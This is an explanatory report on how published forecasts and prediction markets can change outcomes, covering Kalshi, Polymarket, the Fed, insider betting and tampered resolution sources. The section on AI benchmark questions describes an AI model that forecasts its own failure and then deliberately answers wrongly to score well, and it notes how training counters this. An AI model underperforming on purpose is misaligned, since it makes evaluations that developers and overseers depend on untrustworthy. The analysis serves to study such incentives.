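The strongest sign of official interest in prediction markets is a staff working paper that the Fed published in February 2026, by Anthony Diercks of the Federal Reserve Board and two academics. They recommend Kalshi's markets as a new benchmark for measuring expectations and informing monetary policy. About five months before a meeting, Kalshi's errors in forecasting the interest rate were similar to those of professional forecasters. On the day inflation figures came out, Kalshi's median forecast of headline inflation was off by an average of 0.063 percentage points, compared with 0.081 for Bloomberg's survey of economists.

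Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) called the paper a credibility win for the industry. But the paper doesn't represent the Fed's official view, and a finding that prices are accurate doesn't show that the committee uses them. The Fed already collects expectations in other ways. Before every meeting, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks bond dealers how likely they think various decisions are.

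If officials started to rely on Kalshi, traders would have more reason to try to move its prices. Prices for unlikely outcomes would be the easiest to move. Diercks and colleagues warn that these contracts often trade so little that their prices are out of date. An official who saw a 5% chance of a very large rate cut might not realise that the figure came from only a few small trades.

There is less evidence about official use of AI forecasts. Apart from Mantic's work for the British government, The Straits Times lists government policy only as a potential application and gives no example of a decision that a forecast changed. In *AI-based forecasting and market expectations*, Beretta, Dianova and colleagues (2025) ask whether widely available AI could create self-fulfilling prophecies about the economy by changing what people expect of monetary policy. They discuss eight strategies that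 central banks might adopt in response and argue that adapting to AI forecasting should be a priority. Two of the four researchers work at the university of Germany's central bank. Their model is conceptual, so it provides a mechanism to test but doesn't estimate how large the effect might be.

### Balanced and settled meetings

A published forecast is much more likely to influence questions about finely balanced meetings than questions about settled ones. Suppose officials will cut the rate if they judge the economic case for a cut to be above zero, and the uncertainty about their judgment on the day has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a published forecast moves the market's odds enough to lower that threshold by 0.05. The chance of a cut then rises from 50% to 52% if the case was expected to be exactly balanced, but by only about 0.2 percentage points if a cut was already 98%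 likely. The forecast would also be less likely to move the odds in the settled case, because traders would already have strong evidence about the decision.

When market odds are even between two options, a committee's wish to avoid surprising markets gives it no reason to prefer either one. The first forecast that tips the odds one way gives the committee a reason to lean that way, and other traders may anticipate this and push the odds further.

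Central bank officials can often correct a mistaken expectation by giving a speech. But they stop commenting publicly on policy about ten days before a meeting, so a forecast that moves the market's odds during that period is harder for them to counter. Forecasts of close decisions published then are therefore especially influential if traders take them seriously.

A published forecast is also more likely to influence short-term questions than long-term ones. If the Fed postpones a cut until the next meeting to avoid a surprise in September, the answer to a question about September changes, but the answer to one about the rate a year later probably doesn't. A forecast can also strongly influence whether the next cut is a quarter or half a percentage point, even when everyone agrees that a cut is coming.

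## Decisions made by one identifiable person

Many forecasting questions depend on one person's choice, whereas a change in interest rates needs the support of a committee. Examples include whether a minister will resign by June, whom a president will appoint or pardon, whether a chief executive will agree to a merger or release an AI model, and whether a politician will say "tariffs" in a speech. The person deciding can usually read the odds on their own decision, and a few people have responded to such odds in public.

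A question about one person may still depend on other people. *Kalshi prediction site suspends three political candidates* (Cohen, 2026) reported that Matt Klein, a Minnesota state senator, bet $50 that he would win a Democratic primary for Congress. Klein could have made sure he lost by withdrawing, but whether he won depended on voters. *Kalshi fines candidates for betting on their own elections* (Thubron) reported that Mark Moran, a candidate for the Senate in Virginia, bet $100 on himself in a market called "Who will run for public office this year?" Moran alone decided whether he would run. A merger is more like Klein's primary. Either chief executive can usually withdraw, but completing the deal requires approval from both boards and often from shareholders and a regulator. A forecast that influences one chief executive can therefore prevent a merger more easily than it can bring one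 about.

### The Coinbase earnings call

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange then worth about $90 billion, held its quarterly call with investors on 30 October 2025. Kalshi and Polymarket took bets on which words people would say during the call. Traders had staked about $84,000 in total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), and less than $4,000 of it was on Polymarket.

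After the last analyst's question on Coinbase's third-quarter 2025 earnings call, chief executive Brian Armstrong said he had been a little distracted because he was following the prediction market about the call. He said he wanted to get a few words in before the call ended, and listed Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3. The transcript, *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), shows that an analyst had already said "blockchain" but nobody had said the other four.

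Bettors on both sites celebrated, and one on Kalshi thanked Armstrong for "the gift at the end of the call", according to DL News' *Coinbase CEO concludes earnings call by swaying prediction markets. ‘This was fun’*. The words he listed evidently counted. After the questions ended, the chance that anyone would say "Web3" was close to zero, and Armstrong raised it to 100% with one sentence.

He also gave the market as his reason, so this is an unusually clear case of a market changing an outcome. But there is no sign that he chose the words by their odds. He might have read out the same list whether the odds for "Web3" were 20% or 60%. If so, the market's existence changed the probability of the outcome by almost 100 percentage points, but the influence slope α was zero.

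Armstrong wrote the next day that it "was fun" and had happened spontaneously after someone on his team posted a link in the chat. DL News could not tell whether he or any other employee had placed a bet. Coinbase said its internal controls banned employees from taking part in markets about the company.

A forecast is less likely to change the words of a prepared speech. Gabriel Perez, who operated President Trump's teleprompter, used advance notice of speeches to make more than $100,000 on Kalshi, according to NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life* (2026). Perez knew which words were coming but didn't choose them. Once a speechwriter has finished the text, a forecast can change what the speaker says only if the speaker departs from the text.

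### George Santos and the State of the Union

Kalshi also ran a market on whether George Santos, a former congressman, would attend the president's State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) uses an order from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, to describe what he did.

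Santos began buying "yes" contracts on 12 February. Ten days later he asked his followers on X what kind of suit he should wear to the address, and the price rose sharply within hours. He sold at a profit. The next day he called his journey "a nightmare", and the price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting he would attend, which pushed the price up again. About 40 minutes later he began buying "no" contracts. On the day of the address he posted that he was watching it on an airport television. The "no" contracts rose, and he sold those at a profit too.

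George Santos agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits and pay a penalty of the same size, without admitting the CFTC's findings, according to PoliticsNY's *Ex-Rep. George Santos to pay $35K to settle illegal trading probe* (2026). Kalshi banned him for life and fined him another $71,356.

The CFTC said Santos "controlled" the event underlying the contract, according to Foley & Lardner's *CFTC enforcement brings another event contracts case* (2026), but the agency's case concerned what he did to the price. Because he sold each position before the market settled, he could have made the money without changing his travel plans. The order does not show that his bets kept him away.

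### Four motives for responding to the odds

Someone who reads the odds on their own decision may respond in order to make money, for amusement, to confirm or defy what people expect, or because the odds contain useful information.

The profit motive applies only to people who bet, and a bet often doesn't change the decision. In *Kalshi Is a Corruption Time Bomb* (2025), former congressman Adam Kinzinger imagines a market that gives a 90% chance of his voting yes when he intends to vote no. He could bet $1,000 on "no" and collect $10,000 for voting as he had planned. That would be corrupt, but it wouldn't change his vote. The billionaire Stephen Cloobeck bet $10,000 on his own campaign for governor of California and later dropped out, so the money evidently wasn't enough to keep him in the race.

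People also bet on themselves for other reasons. Klein, who co-wrote a bill to ban prediction markets in Minnesota, said he was curious how the market worked. Moran told The New York Times, in *Kalshi fines and suspends 3 political candidates for betting on their races*, that he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of such betting and to his own campaign. Kalshi suspended both men for five years.

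Most of the rules and proposed laws deal only with trading. Kalshi's rule bars people from betting on any event they have influence over, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". *Coming to an election near you* (Motta and Ralston, 2026) notes that the Senate has banned senators and their staff from trading on prediction markets. A bill from Senators Jeff Merkley and Amy Klobuchar would extend a ban to the president, the vice president and all of Congress, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. None of these measures would have stopped Armstrong, who apparently needed only to read the market. The profit motive doesn't apply to a forecast without a market, because an AI company that publishes a forecast pays nobody for making it come true or fail, but the other three motives still apply.

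Amusement is probably a weaker motive when the forecast comes from an AI system. Armstrong had an audience of bettors who stood to win or lose money, and saying words from an AI system's list of likely ones would have been less funny. Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, may also have been joking in August 2025, when he responded to a Kalshi market on whether his country's bitcoin would be worth $1 billion by the end of the year. He wrote, "I could do the funniest thing right now", and the odds rose from 20% to 38%, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Pulse* (2025). His post shows that he had seen the market, but not that he bought any bitcoin because of it.

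Unlike amusement, a wish to confirm or defy expectations depends on the forecast probability. A president who likes to seem unpredictable gets more satisfaction from passing over a candidate whose forecast chance of appointment is 95% than one whose chance is 55%, so α is negative. A minister may resign because staying would look desperate once everyone expects her to go, which makes α positive. If the forecaster doesn't know which kind of person is deciding, even the sign of α is uncertain.

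A person knows her own intentions better than any forecaster does, so anything useful she learns from a forecast of her decision is more likely to be about what other people will do. A minister who reads that she has an 85% chance of resigning within a month may infer that her colleagues are about to abandon her. AI forecasters often publish their reasoning with the probability, and a paragraph about which colleagues have stopped defending her could influence her more than the 85% figure.

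### What it costs to respond

Reach can be close to 1 for these questions because only one person has to see the forecast. Outcome elasticity varies much more. If the forecast is about whether a speaker will use a word they can say without consequence, elasticity may be near 1 if they want to match the forecast and near −1 if they want to defy it. It is usually near zero for a decision that would end the person's career.

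Suppose a forecast makes one of two options more fun, and the person deciding values the extra fun at $100. Without the forecast, she is equally likely to choose either option. The combined value to her of all her other reasons for choosing one option over the other is normally distributed around zero, with the standard deviation shown in the table. All the numbers are invented.

| Decision | Standard deviation of her other reasons | Increase in the chance that she chooses the fun option |
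|---|---|---|
| Adding a word to unscripted remarks | $50 | 48 percentage points |
| Attending an evening event | $2,000 | 2 percentage points |
| Resigning from a highly paid job | $1 million | 0.004 percentage points |

The amusement is worth the same in each row, so it matters less as the stakes rise, whereas the value of information can rise with them. Suppose a chief executive would gain $5 million from a merger and, after reading a forecast, thinks regulators are ten percentage points less likely to approve it. The merger is then worth $500,000 less to her. If her other reasons vary as much as those for resigning from the highly paid job, the chance that she goes ahead falls by about 19 percentage points. A forecast is therefore much more likely to influence a serious decision through the information it provides than through amusement.

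A published merger forecast can also affect a buyer who never reads it, because other investors may trade on it. Suppose a buyer plans to offer $50 a share for a company whose shares trade at $40. If a forecast of the bid pushes the price to $46, the buyer must offer $57.50 to give shareholders the same 25% premium. The buyer may then drop the plan, which would make the forecast self-defeating.

A decision's elasticity depends on how much the decider stands to lose, which may have little to do with how important the decision is to everyone else. A pardon can free someone from decades in prison, yet a president in his last week in office may risk almost nothing by signing it. If he has no strong view of the case, a forecast that leads the news could plausibly affect whether he signs. A forecast is much less likely to affect a pardon that would split the president's party a month before an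 election.

### A chief executive who reads a 90% forecast of dismissal

Suppose an AI system publishes a 90% chance that a company's board will dismiss its chief executive by the end of the year. She will almost certainly hear about the forecast, but the board makes the decision. She can lobby the directors, or resign first to protect her reputation. The directors may also read the forecast and conclude that investors already expect a dismissal, which would make it less disruptive. Or they may delay so that they don't seem to have been forced into it by a leak.

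In an invented example, she has a 5% chance of resigning before the board acts if there is no forecast. If she doesn't resign, the board has a 60% chance of dismissing her. The forecast raises these chances to 25% and 64%.

| Question | Without the forecast | With the forecast | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the board dismiss her? | 57% | 48% | −9 points |
| Will she leave for any reason? | 62% | 73% | +11 points |

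The forecast makes the directors slightly more willing to dismiss her, but it lowers the overall chance of a dismissal because it makes her more likely to leave first. It is therefore self-defeating if the question is whether she will be dismissed, although it would be self-fulfilling if the question covered any departure.

Her response depends mainly on whether she believes the forecast is well informed. She will probably ignore the 90% if she spoke to every director that morning and they all supported her, but she may take it seriously if two of them have stopped returning her calls. Pride matters only a little compared with the value of the job, and amusement does not matter.

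### Whether these questions are the most exposed of all

One reason to think a published forecast could influence these decisions is that people do seem to find the odds on themselves. Klein heard from friends that Kalshi had a market on his race, and Armstrong got a link from a colleague. Zohran Mamdani told a crowd during his campaign for mayor of New York that Kalshi had his chances in the 90s, CBS News' *Wanna bet?* reported. But these are people whose reactions became public. Kalshi had more than 3,500 markets at the time, and many people named in them may never have looked.

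The person making the decision can also change the outcome alone, whereas a voter needs thousands of others to do the same and a trader has to outweigh everyone who disagrees. According to Akin Gump's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, CFTC staff have warned that contracts may be easier to manipulate if they settle on the action of "a single individual or a small group of individuals", such as a referee. An athlete can also change an outcome alone by deliberately spoiling one play.

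The decider must also be able to act in time and with little effort or expense. Armstrong changed several answers in the last moments of a call, so the short lead time did not stop him. The decider must also have some reason to respond to the forecast. When all these conditions hold, one reader can raise the probability of an event from almost zero to almost one, and few other questions are as open to influence.

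The main objection is that serious decisions have much stronger causes than odds. Ministers resign over scandals, illness and lost votes, and companies merge because the price is right. In Kinzinger's hypothetical, a congressman votes as he had planned despite the 90% odds and the chance to make $9,000. The confirmed cases fit this objection well, since the only clear change in an outcome was a handful of words, and nobody appears to have documented a resignation, pardon or merger caused by odds.

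The objection is convincing for most high-stakes decisions, but it is weaker when the person deciding is almost evenly torn, or when a few days' difference in timing would change the answer to the forecasting question, as with the product launch described earlier. A scandal may make a minister's resignation nearly certain, but a forecast that she will leave office by the end of June could still embarrass her into waiting until 2 July.

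## AI developers, model releases and benchmark scores

The people who decide when an AI company releases a model may have built the AI that forecasts their decision, and they may use it at work. Most ministers and chief executives who read forecasts about themselves have no connection to the forecaster. A question may even be about the forecaster itself. In spring 2026, a Metaculus tournament for AI systems asked whether OpenAI would file for an IPO before 15 March. An entrant that ran on an OpenAI model would have been predicting what its own maker would do.

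### Forecasters asked about themselves

Commercial forecasters already use models from companies whose actions they may have to forecast. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Mantic describes training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 resolved questions. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found used two from this model and one each from OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Three of the five forecasts thus came from OpenAI models, one of which Mantic had retrained. Mantic's intended subjects include technology and business, so a client might well ask whether OpenAI will release its next model before Google does.

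A model's training data normally contains nothing about its developer's current plans, because training ended before the company made them. Readers may still assume that the model has inside information. If an OpenAI model gives a 90% chance that OpenAI will launch a product in June, a journalist may treat the forecast as a leak, and customers may put off signing a contract in May. The company might then launch early or deny the story. The same forecast from another company's model would probably attract less attention.

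A model might also be too optimistic about the company that made it. To check, researchers could compare GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on questions about both companies' releases. If GPT-5 were eight points more optimistic than Gemini about OpenAI's releases but no more optimistic about Google's, at least one of the models would be biased, and researchers could tell which once enough of the questions had resolved. This bias matters more than random error because it moves readers in the same direction every time.

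Some questions are about the forecaster's own score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI models. The forecaster can change these outcomes even if nobody reads its forecast. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem if it tries its best. If it forecasts 60% and tries its best, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it forecasts 0% and then deliberately gives a wrong answer, its Brier score is 0, the best possible. It doesn't need to remember the forecast during the test if it has a habit of predicting failure and then failing.

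Keeping the forecast private wouldn't remove this incentive. Ordinary training counteracts it by rewarding models for solving problems. A developer can avoid it altogether by never rewarding a model for forecasts of its own results.

### Release dates

Once a model is ready, a few managers usually decide when to release it, and they can often easily move the date by several days. Suppose a company plans to launch on 30 June, and the actual date is normally distributed around the plan with a standard deviation of ten days. The managers read a forecast that a rival will launch on 29 June, and they move their own planned date two days earlier. The chance of a launch by 30 June rises from 50% to 58%, while the chance of a launch by 20 July rises by only 0.9 percentage points.

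The company changed its launch date because of a forecast about its rival. A developer who checks only whether each forecast affected the outcome it predicted would miss this.

Test results can affect a release decision more than any published forecast. Suppose a company plans to release a model in October but shelves the release in September because the model took unauthorised actions in internal tests. A published forecast of a 95% chance of an October release could not have changed the test results, though it might have made the delay more embarrassing. A forecast would have been more likely to affect the date if the model had passed and the managers had been choosing between the last week of October and the first week of November.

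### Employees who bet on their employers' plans

Odds on a release can also be accurate because someone who knows the company's plan is betting. OpenAI fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message from Fidji Simo, its head of applications. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the message from a report by Wired. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so the trades may not have been about a release.

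The analytics firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions around events at OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). In the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000. These suspicions are based only on trading patterns, and outsiders who guessed well could have made some of the bets.

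A case at Google is more detailed but unproven, and reportedly concerned search rankings rather than an AI model. In May 2026, prosecutors charged a software engineer with fraud and money laundering, alleging that he had used confidential company information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Fortune (2026) reported that Google put him on leave and called such betting "a serious breach of our policies". In September he asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

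When an insider bets on a release, the odds move towards the date the company has already chosen, so they will closely match the release date even if no manager saw them. An employee with a large bet on a late launch would have a motive to delay it, perhaps by reporting a minor fault the day before the deadline, but nothing made public in either case suggests that anybody did this.

### One problem short on FrontierMath

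A single problem can decide how a forecasting question about a benchmark resolves. Another question in the spring tournament was whether any model evaluated by Epoch AI, a research organisation, would score at least 40.0% on FrontierMath Tier 4 before 1 May 2026. Tier 4 then had 50 exceptionally hard mathematics problems. Epoch had published two as examples and scored models on the other 48, so each problem was worth about 2.1 percentage points and a model needed to solve 20 to reach the threshold.

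Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 problems, a record at the time. On 23 April, eight days before the deadline, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed a score of 39.6%, or 19 problems, for GPT-5.5 Pro. No higher score seems to have appeared in time, so the answer was almost certainly no.

Two groups could have affected the answer. AI companies decided how much computing power to use and when to release their models, and Epoch's staff decided which models to test and how. The table gives invented estimates for a forecast published in February.

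| Who could affect the answer | Reach | Uptake | Outcome elasticity | Share allowed by lead time | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and researchers at AI companies | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0008 |
| Epoch's staff | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0018 |

Together the slopes come to about 0.003, so raising the forecast by ten points would raise the chance of a yes by about 0.03 points. The companies make little use of the forecast because their researchers have better evidence than any outsider. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions and could test an unreleased model on them at any time. The lead time was too short for a company to train a new model from scratch, but long enough to bring forward a release or run a finished model for longer.

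Epoch's staff would very likely have seen a question that named their organisation, and their decisions could easily have changed a model's score by more than one problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) for each problem. In January 2026 it corrected errors in two problems and raised several models' scores. When it tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, technical faults interrupted 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch generally counted these as wrong, a choice that affected up to 17 percentage points of the score. xAI had paid for the test, though Epoch says it kept full editorial control.

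The elasticity for Epoch's staff is still close to zero in the table because they have a reputation to protect and publish their changes. Anyone who changed a rule to settle a forecasting question would have to explain the change to every company on the benchmark.

A separate worry is that OpenAI could train a model on the answers to the problems it has access to. GPT-5.4 Pro's results don't support this worry. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those Epoch had kept back, a difference Epoch found was not statistically significant.

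Benchmarks can also change before a question resolves. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September*, possibly because of this change. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* avoids this problem because its rules require switching to any updated version of comparable difficulty.

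### Extra attempts and selective results

A developer can often raise a published score without improving the model. Suppose a model always solves 15 of the 48 problems, has an even chance on each of 8 others and never solves the rest. It solves 19 on average, and its chance of solving at least 20 in one run is 36%. If the developer runs the test three times and publishes only the best result, the chance that the published score is at least 20 rises to 74%. With five runs it is about 90%.

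Real models vary between runs too. GPT-5.4 scored 27.1% in OpenAI's table. When Epoch ran the model ten more times at its highest effort setting and counted every problem it solved at least once, the total was 38%, the same as the score of the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro. Nobody would normally report this total as the model's score, but it shows how many more problems the model could sometimes solve.

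The same selection can decide a betting market. Polymarket has run markets on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. These markets settle according to a public leaderboard, where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Suppose the true rating of a company's model is ten points below its rival's, and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of ten points. If each company submits one version, the weaker company ranks higher 24% of the time. If it privately tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the highest rating, it ranks higher about 68% of the time. The advantage shrinks if the leaderboard discards the votes from private testing and rates the chosen version using only new votes.

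A forecast could prompt this kind of selection. Managers who read that a rival has an 80% chance of finishing the month in first place might submit nine more versions, which costs far less than training a better model. The outcome elasticity is therefore much higher than for FrontierMath, where GPT-5.4 Pro would have needed to solve two more very hard problems. But the managers can already see the leaderboard, so a forecast is likely to influence them only if it includes information that isn't there yet, such as a rival's coming release.

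### Whether forecasts of AI progress fulfil themselves

Forecasts of AI progress in general have a much larger audience. Investors who expect AI systems to match human workers within a few years may pay for more data centres, and talented graduates may join AI companies instead of banks. Some people therefore argue that short timelines, meaning forecasts that very capable AI will arrive soon, are partly self-fulfilling.

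Moore's law is the usual precedent for a forecast that influenced what it predicted. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. The prediction became a target for the industry. Chipmakers can't make smaller transistors without new machines from their suppliers, and suppliers don't want to develop those machines before chipmakers are ready to buy them. With a shared timetable, each company could plan around when the others would be ready, and from the 1990s the industry published detailed roadmaps for this purpose.

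No one can observe how the chip industry would have developed without Moore's law, so the size of its effect is unknown. Companies would have made transistors smaller anyway, because smaller ones were cheaper and faster. The target's influence was also limited, since progress slowed in the 2010s as the engineering became harder, even though everyone in the industry still knew the timetable.

Most AI timelines are less useful for coordination than a chip roadmap. An electricity company can decide what to build from a forecast that the largest data centre will need five gigawatts by 2029, but not from a forecast of human-level AI by 2030. If the company builds that supply, the data centre forecast is more likely to come true.

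The main objection is that the speed of AI progress depends on computing power and research, and forecasts have little effect on either. Suppose the computing power behind the largest models grows fourfold each year. A milestone that requires 1,000 times today's amount would then be about five years away. If optimistic forecasts permanently raise spending by 10%, and computing power rises in proportion, the milestone arrives only 25 days sooner, because computing power would soon have grown by that much anyway. If the forecasts instead raise annual growth from 4 times to 4.4 times, it arrives about four months sooner.

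These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty about the date. If the standard deviation is three years, arriving 25 days sooner raises the chance of meeting a deadline by at most 0.9 percentage points, and four months sooner by about four. A single published forecast has far less effect than all of them combined. Even if raising that forecast by ten percentage points increased the whole industry's spending by 0.1% (hundreds of millions of dollars), α would be about 0.001.

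The objection is weaker if progress depends on a few discoveries that more researchers would make sooner, or if a forecast starts a race between governments. But a frightening forecast can slow progress. If a government responded to one by delaying the largest training runs for six months, the delay would be about seven times as long as the 25 days gained from the extra spending. A forecaster can't easily tell which response would be larger, so the sign of α is uncertain for questions about distant milestones. Forecasts probably have more influence on the answers to questions about the responses themselves, such as whether a company will raise its spending plans this year or a parliament will pass an AI law, because fewer people decide them and those people have reason to read the forecasts.

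## Attention counts and resolution sources that can be altered

A forecast of how many people will watch a video can raise the count just by mentioning the video, because some readers will go and watch it. Forecasts about music charts, search rankings and user reviews can affect the results in the same way, because these also measure people's attention. A forecast of AI progress, by contrast, can bring a milestone closer only by changing what companies or governments do.

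Someone can also change the answer by altering the resolution source, like the clerk in the earlier example who posts a false election tally. Readers can add genuine views just out of curiosity, but a person who falsifies a record needs a reason to take the risk and either access to the record or power over someone who has it.

### Twenty thousand extra viewers

Suppose a question asks whether a video will have a million views by Sunday, and a popular AI forecast brings it 20,000 extra views. This changes the answer from no to yes if the video would otherwise have finished 5,000 views short, but not if it would have finished 500,000 short.

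Nobody knows the final count in advance, so the table uses a normal distribution for the count without the forecast, centered on an expected value below the threshold. Each entry shows how many percentage points the extra 20,000 viewers add to the chance of a yes.

| Standard deviation of the final count | Expected to finish 5,000 short | Expected to finish 500,000 short |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 views (weeks left) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
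| 50,000 views (days left) | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| 5,000 views (hours left) | 84.0 | 0.0 |

The distance to the threshold matters most near the deadline, as it does with share prices, but a forecast published that late may not have time to attract 20,000 people.

An audience of that size is plausible for a forecast that spreads on social media, though most forecasts reach far fewer people. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the X account NewsWire, which describes itself as powered by Polymarket, gets more than 200 million impressions in an average month, and one misleading post about NASA got over 20 million. If one in a thousand of that post's impressions had led someone to watch a video, the video would have gained about 20,000 views.

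If the same 20,000 people watch the video whatever the forecast is, the influence slope α is zero, as it probably was when Coinbase's chief executive read out his list of words. But people may share a confident forecast more widely. Suppose a forecast of 50% brings 10,000 viewers and one of 90% brings 20,000. The close video with days left then has a 54% chance of resolving yes after the lower forecast and a 62% chance after the higher one, so α is about 0.2.

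### Ratings, searches and posts

Review scores can be easier to shift than view counts because many films and books have few ratings. Suppose a film has an average of 7.95 out of 10 from 400 users, and the question is whether it will reach 8.0. Ten fans who read the forecast could raise it to 8.0 by each rating the film 10. With 400,000 ratings, it would take 10,000 fans. An average of professional critics' reviews is much less open to this influence, since fans can't add to it.

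Search interest also responds to publicity. A forecast that an actor will be the year's most searched person will lead some readers to look him up, but a few thousand searches hardly affect a national ranking. According to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026), the Google engineer charged over his Polymarket bets had allegedly seen internal data on what people were searching for. Like the teleprompter operator who bet on the president's speeches, he would have known the answer without changing it. The same was true of an editor on a YouTube channel whom Kalshi suspended for betting on what its videos would contain, according to Katten's *Know The Outcome?* (2026).

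In questions about how often a public figure posts, that person can change the count but readers can't. Polymarket runs markets on the number of Elon Musk's posts in a given period, and one for a week in June 2026 had $1.3 million in trades, according to Struct, a site that displays prediction-market data. The possible answers are narrow ranges such as 220 to 239, so Musk could change the result with a few extra posts. Polymarket counts the posts with its own tracker. A deleted post still counts if it stayed up for the roughly five minutes the tracker takes to record it.

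### False streams on a music chart

Both real enthusiasm and fraud can move music charts. Streams of "Earrings" by Malcolm Todd rose by about 70% in one day, and on 29 June 2026 the song topped Spotify's daily American chart for the first time. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 streams that it did not believe came from genuine listeners, and the song dropped to fourth, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* (2026). Kalshi had already used the inflated figures to pay out on a market with about $3 million in trades on June's most-streamed song.

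There is no suggestion that Todd or his team took part. The reports name no culprit, so the evidence for a link to betting is the timing and the suspicious trades. The link is plausible because fake streams are cheap compared with what a bettor can win, as The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) points out.

If a forecast had instead persuaded fans to play the song another 500,000 times, the rise would have been real and Spotify would have had no reason to remove it. A lawyer quoted by Webull called paying people to stream a song on their own accounts "a gray area", because the listening is real even if somebody coordinates it. Legal or not, such payments change how much people play the song, unlike bots, which change only the recorded count.

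### The map of Myrnohrad

In November 2025, Polymarket ran a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. The resolution source was an online map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. Under the rules shown on Struct, the answer was yes if any part of one intersection appeared in red on the map by the deadline, even if Russia later lost it again.

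Shortly before the market resolved, someone at ISW coloured the intersection red on its Ukraine war map, although nothing indicated a Russian advance there and Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town. The change was gone by the next morning, but Polymarket had already paid the winners, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. Users had put $1.3 million into the market, and a few stood to profit by as much as 33,000%.

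ISW confirmed the edit two days later in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), calling it unauthorised and apologising to readers. It dated the edit to the night of 15 to 16 November, whereas 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* put it before 10:48 UTC on the 15th. ISW also removed a researcher's name from its website. One source told Responsible Statecraft that he had been fired, but ISW did not confirm this, and the outlet reported no bet in his name. The motive for the edit is therefore strongly suspected but not confirmed.

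A forecaster who had given Russia a 1% chance would have been right about the battle but received a Brier score of 0.98, almost the worst possible. A developer who trained a model on that answer would have taught it to predict the map's errors. This can also happen when developers train on resolved questions, because the false answer stays in the dataset unless somebody corrects it.

### Threats over a missile report

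On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh without injuring anyone. Polymarket had a market on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles did not count as strikes. To win, people who had bet on "no" needed the explosion to have come from the debris of an intercepted missile.

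Fabian describes what followed in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me* (2026). At first, strangers politely asked him to correct his report. Someone circulated a forged email in which he appeared to promise a correction. Like the fake polls described earlier, the email could mislead readers without altering the source. A bettor offered another journalist a share of his winnings if the journalist persuaded Fabian to change the story. A man calling himself Haim then threatened Fabian's life, mentioned his family and said Fabian was about to cost him $900,000.

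Fabian told The Washington Post (*A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats*, 2026) that he had considered giving in because the detail hardly mattered to anyone else. He left the report unchanged and went to the police. Polymarket banned the accounts involved and said it would give their details to the authorities. The market was still in dispute in mid-March, after two provisional "yes" resolutions, according to Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report*. Holders of a cryptocurrency token would vote on the final answer.

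The Post calculated that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, and bettors wagered another $7 million during the dispute. They could not change what had landed near Beit Shemesh, but they could still influence the answer to the question. When a question's source can be altered, lead time therefore runs until the question resolves, which can be days after the event.

### The temperature in Paris

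On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded brief, sudden jumps in temperature. Polymarket used the station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. One user won $21,398 on 15 April by betting on 22°C, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026). Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual amount for April.

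Météo-France, the national weather agency, filed a complaint of tampering, which it told DL News was based on physical findings about one of its instruments and an analysis of the sensor's data. This is good evidence that somebody interfered with the equipment, but it doesn't show who. NPR (2026) reported on 23 April that the authorities were still investigating. Any tampering would have changed only the recorded temperature, not the weather over Paris, and another sensor in the city showed no such spike.

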